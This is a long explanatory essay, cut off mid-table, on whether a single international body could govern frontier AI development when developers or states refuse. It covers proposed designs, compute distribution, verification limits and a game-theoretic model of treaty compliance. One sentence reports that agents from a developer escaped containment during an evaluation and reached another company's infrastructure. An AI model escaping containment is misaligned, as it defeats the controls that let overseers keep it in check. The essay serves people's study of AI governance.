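# Whether a single international body can coordinate frontier AI development without developer consensus

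## What a coordinating body would do, and whose agreement it would need

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The developers are few and nearly all American or Chinese companies, though a state project that trained such systems would also count as a developer. Since 2023, researchers, governments and people inside the industry have proposed coordinating these developers through a single international body with authority to set rules for frontier AI development and to check or enforce compliance. Whether it could work if some developers or their governments refused to take part depends a good deal on its purpose and on who refused.

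The case for coordination starts from competition. A developer that holds a model back for six months of testing loses customers, staff and investment while its rivals carry on. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay does little to protect the public. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made this argument in a 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist.

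Governments face a version of the same problem. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argued that the geopolitical rewards of AI may make states unwilling to regulate it adequately. They added that national rules may not protect even the country that passes them, since AI products, misuse and accidents all cross borders. (Several of these authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the argument does not come only from outside the industry.)

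Public reporting shows no international organisation with binding authority over frontier AI development at the start of December 2026. Existing arrangements are looser. In November, a group of governments and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, endorsed a French-led declaration on sharing information about serious incidents, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes as voluntary and non-binding. The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten countries signed another declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI technology and its supply chains. The National's editorial *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) says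 such commitments still need to be turned into coherent rules. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers, but it is the law of one regional market. The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN provides a place to coordinate while national governments write and enforce the obligations. It is not yet settled who will have the power to enforce which obligations across borders.

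### Five tasks

Proposals for an international AI body differ widely in what the body would do. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine of them into seven models, from scientific panels to enforcement agencies, and Ho and colleagues list eight functions. Five tasks matter most for the question of refusal, and they are ordered here roughly from least to most demanding.

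Sharing incident reports requires little of members, who tell one another when a system has done something dangerous. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reporting such an event exposes a developer to some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. If one developer keeps quiet, the others miss a warning, but their own reports remain as useful as before.

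A body that sets standards would write common rules for testing models, securing them and deciding whether to release them. Each company now writes its own. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, notes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they share no common benchmark. Experts can draft a standard without anyone's permission, but getting developers to follow it is harder. Ho and colleagues also expected AI to advance too quickly for the drafters to keep up easily.

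Inspection is a larger step, because the party being inspected has to grant access. Ho and colleagues put audits, evaluations, certificates and licences under this heading. Verification is the general term for the ways others can check that a party keeps its commitments. An inspector might visit a data centre, examine training records, or work inside a company with continuing access to its systems (an embedded evaluator). All of these expose trade secrets, and some may expose military secrets. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", though they were somewhat hopeful about cases where the great powers share an interest in safety.

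Limiting the pace of development, or pacing, covers anything from a cap on the compute used in a training run to a full pause. (Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems.) Pacing is not among the eight functions in the 2023 paper, although one of them, control over inputs such as chips, could be used for it. A refusal does more damage to pacing than to an incident channel, because even one capable developer that refuses to slow down can gain an advantage over all those that comply.

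The last task is for the body to develop frontier AI itself, with pooled money, staff and chips. It could do this alongside other developers or as a monopoly. Miailhe suggests that middle powers pool their resources in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Such a project would work alongside private companies and need agreement only from those who pay for it. A monopoly would require every other developer to stop building frontier systems, which amounts to a pace limit of zero for outsiders. Only the monopoly belongs at the top of the scale, since a joint laboratory, however expensive, requires less of outsiders than an inspection does.

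### Three ways to lack consensus

Developer consensus means that all leading developers agree to accept a common rule and the body that applies it. A body can lack that agreement in three situations, which call for different remedies. Much depends on a developer's home state, the state whose law governs the developer and can compel it.

*Companies object but their home states agree.* Suppose OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China both call a testing rule ruinous, but Washington and Beijing have accepted it. Each government can write the rule into domestic law and leave its courts and regulators to handle the objection. The companies can still put up considerable resistance, because they employ most of the people who understand the systems, can move some work abroad, and can lobby their governments to reconsider.

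If a developer's home state objects, a coordinating body can bargain with that government, go ahead without it, or ask other members to put pressure on it. No court or police force has the power over a state that a state has over a company. The developer's own opinion may then count for little, since its government may forbid it to admit inspectors even if it would gladly do so.

*Most developers agree and one or two do not.* This is a majority without a consensus. A holdout is a party that refuses to join, or that joins and later leaves. How much a holdout matters depends on how capable it is. A company two years behind the leaders could ignore a pause for some time without changing what the others decide, but the leading company could not. It also matters whether the holdout's government supports it, so this situation overlaps with those above. It needs separate treatment because it raises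 the question of how many developers, and which ones, can hold out before an agreement fails.

Five tasks and three situations make fifteen pairings, and there is no reason to expect one answer for all of them. An incident channel can be useful without one or two of the companies. A standard might work despite a state's objection if that state's companies want to sell abroad. A pause that binds everyone but the front-runner could leave its members worse off than no pause. Historical cases also fall into different pairings. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for a world atomic authority, would have had that authority run the dangerous work itself, and the Soviet Union objected. The plan's failure is good evidence about that pairing, but much weaker evidence about, say, an inspectorate that governments want and companies dislike.

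### Who holds the power in late 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a trading-news site, lists China's Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the makers of highly ranked models. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States leads by about six and a half months. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are smaller. The United States and China therefore have jurisdiction over practically the whole frontier. If they agreed on a rule, they could apply it to nearly every leading developer through domestic law. Rejection by either country would leave a large gap.

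However, a government with jurisdiction over a company does not necessarily control what the company uses. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a firm is headquartered from where production happens. By their count, companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern. They warn that neither headquarters nor production alone establishes government control.

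Compute is probably the easiest part of the industry to count, though the figures depend on whether one counts computing power or chips. The best current source is *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips through customs records and production data. It estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of those chips are weaker models.

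Miailhe gives an older set of figures that still circulates, with 75% for the United States, 15% for China and about 5% for the European Union. The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which covers large computing clusters as of May 2025. The older and newer counts use different methods, so the drop from 15% to 10% does not by itself show that China has lost ground.

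Ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71%.

The location and ownership of chips don't establish who uses them, because customers can rent them from another continent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives this caution about its own national totals. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplies about a fifth of the compute available to China, and about a third of what Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models. A great deal of compute is also not used by the top developers at all, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. A coordinating body that watched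 only the well-known companies would miss many chips that others might use to train a model.

### Four ways to get compliance

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the motive. A developer that reports its incidents as required is complying, whether it does so out of conviction or because its chip supplier would otherwise stop deliveries. Some writers use "legitimacy" to mean that a body's right to rule is accepted, and others to mean that the body actually has that right. A body can get compliance from a developer that denies its legitimacy, though it will probably have to monitor that developer more closely.

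Consent is the easiest route to coordination, because no one has to enforce a rule that developers and states agree to and keep. The November declaration rests on consent, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. Whether consent lasts depends on what each party stands to gain by leaving, which a simple model of rivalry can describe more precisely.

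A coordinating body that relies on national law needs the agreement of developers' home governments rather than of the developers. States agree on a rule, and each imposes it on the developers under its jurisdiction. Governments can compel developers this way, but the effects can be broader than the rule requires. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. This route does not work for a developer whose home state objects.

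Controls on chips and other inputs can work across borders without the target's agreement, because so few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The US government already uses this position. Under a rule of 16 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents more than a small amount of compute to Chinese companies.

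Smuggling undermines chip controls, though. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The controls may also weaken over time, because Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Particular governments, above all the American one, hold these controls, and an international body could use them only if those governments agreed. Using them can also harm diplomatic relations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who count the new chip curbs among the strains on the US–China truce.

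The remaining route is a market-access condition, under which only those who comply may sell to or buy from the members of an agreement. It overlaps with chip control, since a holdout might want to buy chips, but it lets anyone who accepts the rule regain access. *International AI Institutions* discusses a related unilateral mechanism, the "Brussels Effect", in which European rules spill over into other jurisdictions. The pressure on a holdout grows with the size of the members' market and the holdout's need for customers there. The condition would put little pressure on a military project that sells nothing, or on a developer content to publish its model for anyone to download.

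## The proposed international AI bodies and what each does about a refusal

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out one of the early detailed designs, an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to their own governments. It relies on market-access conditions. Other proposals would control the supply of chips or replace competing developers with a joint project. The differences between these designs are clearest in what happens after somebody refuses.

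### Certifying states

The organization would draft minimum standards for frontier AI, then check whether each state had written them into law and had regulators capable of enforcing them. Trager and colleagues sketched standards that would require three kinds of licence: one for each developer, one for any model that took more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations to train (FLOP, the individual calculations in a training run), and one for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would issue the licences and deal with the companies. A state too small to run such a regulator could ask the organization to monitor its firms.

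The arrangement comes from aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. The UN's aviation agency sets safety standards and audits whether states meet them, but governments decide whose aircraft to admit. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country doesn't meet the standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

If a company begins a large training run without a licence, its home regulator can penalise it, and licensed data centres are not allowed to rent it chips. If the regulator ignores the violation, the organization can withdraw the state's certificate. This penalises every AI company in the country, including those that complied, so they have good reason to complain to their government.

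A state that rejects the standards gets no certificate. Members stop importing its AI products and any goods whose supply chains involved its AI, and they can stop selling it chips. Trager and colleagues suggested making these bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with a holdout would risk losing its own certificate. Punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, so each state would rather leave it to the others. They thought the condition would help because the bans would already be in every member's domestic law, so members would punish violators by default and would have to coordinate to avoid doing so.

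A large holdout is much harder to handle. Trager and colleagues warned that if a key market left, the compulsory bans might become optional and the agreement might collapse. The United States is the obvious candidate, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and members that barred American AI would cut themselves off from most of the industry. The design is better suited to a holdout that depends heavily on member markets and whose products members can do without. Trager and colleagues also acknowledged that border controls are harder to apply to software than to physical goods, and their scheme excludes military and intelligence systems.

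The older regimes offer some encouragement. The share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues noted that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, though better aircraft presumably account for much of that improvement. An AI organization would also lack an advantage those regimes had, because the permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agree about air safety but have diverging interests in AI.

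The scheme requires states to agree on minimum standards, though a small group of them could start and admit others later. It does not depend on developers' consent. Firms would help write the standards, but their governments would apply them.

### Inspectors and chip suppliers

In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a more intrusive body in *Governance of superintelligence*. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and would inspect any AI project above a threshold of capability or compute.

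Trager and colleagues doubted that the IAEA's methods would transfer easily to AI. The agency refers violations to the Security Council, which is a slow and highly political process. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspections also verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China would have the status in AI that nuclear powers have under the treaty, so an AI body with the same rules would exempt the home states of nearly every leading developer.

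In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) tied such an agency to the chip supply. His International AI Agency would develop safeguards, monitor whether states applied them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. A company that rejected its government's rules would not get permission to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run, and if a state rejected the agency's safeguards, none of its companies would get imported chips.

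Belfield argued that chips suit this treatment better than nuclear materials do. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But an import ban is little use against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and only partly effective against China, which makes some of its own. Belfield also conceded that his case would weaken if better algorithms or widely distributed training reduced the need for huge data centres. In January 2025, President Trump revoked some of the national regulation Belfield hoped to build on, an order that required American developers to report large training runs.

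*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving oversight to the network of government AI safety institutes. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. The institutes could order a pause if they found the risks unacceptable. This demands less than an immediate ban, so reluctant governments might be more willing to sign.

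However, it relies heavily on the auditors' judgement. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model may pass a test of dangerous knowledge without being dangerous in practice. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. A developer could therefore make a respectable technical argument against an order to pause, and a sympathetic home state could repeat it.

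### A ban led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published a much more demanding draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

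The treaty would create an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. The technical body would track chips, verify how their owners use them, and control research. Any council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

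The proposal by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a run could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, had approved it in writing. These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability.

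Other proposals set very different compute thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Miotti and Wasil, borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to create a global moratorium. Scholefield and colleagues put its threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and list others at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act presumes a special level of risk above 10²⁵, but regulates such models rather than banning them.

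The MIRI draft would also require owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. States would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories. The draft restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because either could make the compute limits useless. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

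*If a company refuses,* its home state has to stop it. Each member would pass laws against the forbidden training and research, with penalties severe enough to deter violations. Under the proposal, the US government could take control of chips through eminent domain and compensate the owners. American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Employees who reported violations would have a right to protection, and other members would offer them asylum.

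If a member appears to be cheating, another member can raise a concern. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. The council can then order a challenge inspection, and the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand that the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

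Protective actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members could use them against outsiders as well as each other. They would normally try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, and any use of force would have to be a proportionate last resort. But a single member could act on its own judgement, and the council would review the action afterwards.

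*If a state never joins,* members withhold chips and chip-making equipment. Its companies could still rent monitored chips in member states, although under the proposal members could close that route too. If credible evidence showed that the state was trying to build superintelligence, it could face protective actions, including a strike on its data centres. Members would have promised each other not to retaliate for such a strike, but the outsider would not have, so striking a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

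Leaving would be almost as hard as staying outside. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, surrender its large clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus and, under the draft's general voting rule, so does a finding that a country has broken the treaty. The United States or China could therefore veto either one when it was the suspect, which is when the procedure matters most. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification, with access to everything the technical body collects. If one caught the other cheating, it could threaten to leave the treaty or act alone. Enforcement between the two therefore relies on deterrence, and the international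 body mainly supplies the evidence.

The draft does not require every state to agree at the start. Its authors estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. The two governments could use that time to deal with the other states, but the authors acknowledged that neither was yet worried enough to try.

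### A joint project

A joint project would replace the rivals with one developer, much as the Baruch Plan would have done for atomic energy. The purest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) The consortium would build the most advanced systems, and its members would prohibit everyone else from doing so. In the version that Scholefield and colleagues describe, only the consortium could train systems using 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

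A company that refused to stop would be breaking its home state's law. If a state refused, it would end the consortium's monopoly, and the consortium's laboratory could not stop it alone. Members would have to use trade restrictions, chip controls or force, as they would under a ban. Unlike a ban, the project could offer to share the technology with a holdout, but it would still need enforcement.

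A "CERN for AI" that works alongside private companies avoids this difficulty by making no demands on them. Trager and colleagues observe that such research projects do not regulate anyone, and regard them as a possible complement to a body that does. If OpenAI declined to take part, both it and the laboratory could carry on, so the project would be easy to start but of little use for pacing frontier development.

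Belfield suggested moving gradually from one kind of project to the other. The United States and its allies would run a pilot with private companies, increase the investment if it succeeded, and only later bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Consensus is a goal of this plan, and the allies' control of advanced chips gives others a reason to join.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is more specific about who would be in charge. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The project's founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states, including China, could pay to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop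 AGI.

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be on sale to later members and to companies, which would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model or how to enforce the rules, would need two-thirds. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders together would have 67%, just over that threshold.

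Members could not allow training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. They would also accept oversight to ensure that their own models could not meaningfully automate AI research. A company that objected would again be its home state's responsibility. The company could seek the development contract or buy shares, but it could not run a rival frontier project without permission.

States that did not join but verifiably stayed below the limit and did not attack members would receive part of the profits, the right to buy access to models, and commitments that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. States that stayed out and ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade. These terms might satisfy a country with no realistic hope of building AGI. China would probably find them much less attractive, since it would be accepting an American majority over a technology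 that might decide the balance of power.

American refusal would end the project, so the Forethought proposal considers how allies might bring the United States in, for example by withholding chip-making machines or threatening to sell them to China. Its author also has doubts about the whole scheme, citing bureaucracy, the concentration of power and its novelty, and reports having become more hesitant since first writing the proposal.

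### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought modelled its project on Intelsat, an organisation that a group of mostly Western governments created in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. Members voted according to their investment. The American share began at 61%, but under the interim agreement the United States needed some support from other members for important decisions. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the board and required members to consult the organisation before setting up a competing international system.

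The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat survived that refusal comfortably because a second network did it little harm. Its dominance of international satellite traffic ended largely because its leading member, the United States, changed its policy. In 1984, President Reagan declared that separate systems were in the national interest, which cleared the way for private American competitors. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

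The satellite precedent shows that weighted votes can bring a dominant state into an organisation and that its share can fall later. It gives less reason to expect that state to stay committed to a monopoly. Competition in satellites lowered prices for customers, but a second AGI project could restart the race that the first was meant to stop.

### What others can verify

Large data centres are the easiest thing to check because they have a visible footprint and draw a great deal of power, and companies often announce them. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s, but were much less sure about smaller ones.

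This makes the choice of threshold important. They calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to larger clusters and to Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming the chips work together without loss of efficiency.

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Can outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
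|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Probably difficult | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ is fairly easy to enforce, because crossing it in a reasonable time would require a very large data center. A limit of 10²⁴ could be crossed in under two weeks by a cluster that agencies might well miss, so the stricter proposals need far more cooperation from the states being inspected. The laxer proposals would allow much more capable models, and their safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

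Counting new chips is feasible because their production depends on so few suppliers. The industry relies on TSMC, gets its most advanced lithography machines from one Dutch company (ASML), and gets most of its specialised memory from two or three firms. Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. About 2,900 H100 equivalents, or one per cent of Epoch AI's lowest figure for chips smuggled into China, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days.

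Knowing where the chips are doesn't show whether they are training a model or running a finished one, since both can happen in the same building. Inspectors can look for differences in power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. They can also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model does. All of these methods require access to the site. Belfield mentions a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips and treats a late reply as a sign that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The owner would still have to cooperate.

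Secure remote monitoring is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip features able to resist a covert effort by a state would take two to five years to develop. By late 2025 they had seen no significant progress and judged that development would still take two to five years. Once the technology existed, they thought engineers could retrofit chips at known locations in one or two years.

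Some activities would be hard to verify even with inspectors on site. A few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention. Interviews and whistleblowers might help, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but they would not guarantee detection. It is also much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing forbidden research than whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues considered this a minor problem because models did not seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially. In the 2026 statement, employees asked for international coordination to pace automated research, which suggests that the problem has become more pressing.

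Some kinds of verification thus depend on consent more than others. Satellites and sales records can reveal a large site in a state that refuses every inspection, but they can't reliably show what is running there. Other governments can respond to the number of chips a holdout has, or to their suspicions, but they will rarely have proof that it has crossed a training limit. This is one reason so many of the designs fall back on withholding chips.

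### One body or several

Some scholars think seeking a single body is a mistake. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, argued in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI is more likely to end up under overlapping institutions. In their view, AI raises too many different problems, and the major powers disagree about too many of them, for one organisation to handle.

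In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) found the arguments more evenly balanced. They thought a central body could be efficient and have more political power, but it might also be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to attract a broad membership while imposing strict rules. They also thought a badly designed central body that governments could not easily change might be worse than having several bodies.

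The argument for separate agreements is especially strong when states refuse. If one treaty covers incident reports, standards, inspections and pacing, a government that objects to inspections may reject the whole treaty. With separate agreements, it can still report incidents, and a dispute over one agreement need not end the others.

The usual objection to overlapping bodies is that states can choose the most lenient one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp accepted that a well-designed central body could deter this, though they thought a choice of forums sometimes had benefits. The danger seems small for incident reports, since a second channel doesn't weaken the first. It is more serious for pacing. If one group of states capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and another at 10²⁷, developers in the first group would hold back while those in the second moved ahead.

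Pacing needs a common limit and evidence that both sides trust, but it doesn't need a single organisation. The United States and China could write the same limit into their own laws and verify each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues themselves expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons, where the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arms-reduction treaties have different origins. Trager and colleagues allow for stricter clubs alongside a global standard, and for separate rules on military AI.

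The table below sets each design against three kinds of refusal. Where the proposals leave a response open, it gives the likely consequence.

| Design | A company refuses but its home state agrees | A state with few frontier developers refuses | The United States or China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states (Trager and colleagues) | The national regulator denies it a licence | Members stop buying its AI and may stop selling it chips | Trade bans are costly for members, who may stop enforcing them |
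| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Its government denies it the chips for large training runs | Members stop exporting advanced chips to it | The ban has little effect on the United States and a partial effect on China |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Auditors can order a pause, which the home state would have to enforce | An order to pause does not bind it | Much of the frontier escapes the audits |
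| Ban with control of chips (Scher and colleagues) | The home state imposes penalties and can take control of its chips | Members withhold chips, impose sanctions and may finally use force | The coalition cannot form; after joining, either state can veto an inspection of itself |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | The home state shuts down its frontier project | Members need outside means of pressure to protect the monopoly | The monopoly fails |
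| Majority-American project (Forethought) | The home state blocks training runs above the limit | It forgoes a share of the profits and risks losing AI trade if it exceeds the limit | Without the United States there is no project; China may build a rival |
| "CERN for AI" alongside companies | The company carries on separately | The laboratory proceeds without it | The laboratory proceeds, with less money and talent |

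## When rivals keep an agreement: a worked model and the record of treaties

Developers and governments that accept a limit may later find it profitable to break it, and some will prefer never to sign. Since nobody can compel a powerful state, an agreement between states lasts only while each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it or staying out. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing. A simple model can show what that requires, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the payoffs for real AI companies.

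### Whether breaking a limit pays

Suppose two developers agree to cap their training runs. Each earns R = 6 in every quarter that both respect the cap. A developer that secretly exceeds it earns T = 10, because it moves ahead while its rival holds back. If the agreement breaks down and both race openly, each earns P = 3, because they spend more, neither pulls ahead for long, and an accident becomes more likely.

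A payment next quarter is usually worth less than the same payment now. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the payment's value that remains after a one-quarter delay. With δ = 0.8, a payment of 10 next quarter is worth 8 today. Suppose also that the rival takes m quarters to notice a breach and then races forever.

Keeping the cap is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings in T for m quarters and P from then on, which is worth

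T(1 − δᵐ)/(1 − δ) + δᵐP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for the cap to hold:

δᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers the right-hand side is 4/7, so δ must be at least 0.57 if the rival notices cheating after one quarter, and at least 0.83 if it notices after three quarters. The table also covers slower detection and a larger prize for cheating.

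| Quarters before the rival notices | Lowest δ that keeps the cap (T = 10) | Lowest δ that keeps the cap (T = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A company that discounts its profits at 10% a year has a quarterly δ of about 0.98, which would easily meet most of these conditions. But δ is lower if the agreement might end for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government or a breakthrough by a third developer. If a developer sees a one-in-five chance of this each quarter, its δ is at most 0.8. At 0.8, keeping the cap is worth 30, while breaking it is worth 22 if the rival notices after one quarter and about 32 if the rival takes three. The developer would therefore keep the agreement unless it expected detection to be slow.

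A larger prize makes restraint harder even when detection is fast. As T grows, the right-hand side of the condition approaches 1, so almost any impatience is enough to break the agreement. The formula understates the problem in a winner-takes-all race, because the model assumes that the rival can always bring the cheat's earnings back down to P. A developer with a decisive lead might be beyond retaliation, in which case inspectors would have to discover the breach before the lead became decisive.

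The threat to race forever is also rather hard to believe. After a breach, each developer gets 3 from racing but could get 6 by returning to the agreement, so both have a reason to forgive. A developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Two parties can avoid this problem by requiring the cheat to hold back for a while as the other goes ahead, so that the injured party gains from the punishment.

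With more parties it is harder. In repeated games without renegotiation, patient players can sustain full cooperation, a result known as the folk theorem. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objected that treaty members can and often do renegotiate. Once they can, he wrote, the theorem no longer guarantees full cooperation among three or more. (Scott Barrett is an economist whose work on environmental treaties is the basis for much of what follows.)

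### How many developers join

Suppose there are ten identical developers. A developer that complies with a safety rule loses 10, mostly in time and sales. Its compliance also reduces a danger they all share, and that reduction is worth 4 to each of the ten, including the one that complied. A developer that complied alone would lose 10 and gain 4, so none does. If all ten comply, each gains 40 and loses 10.

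| Developers complying | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
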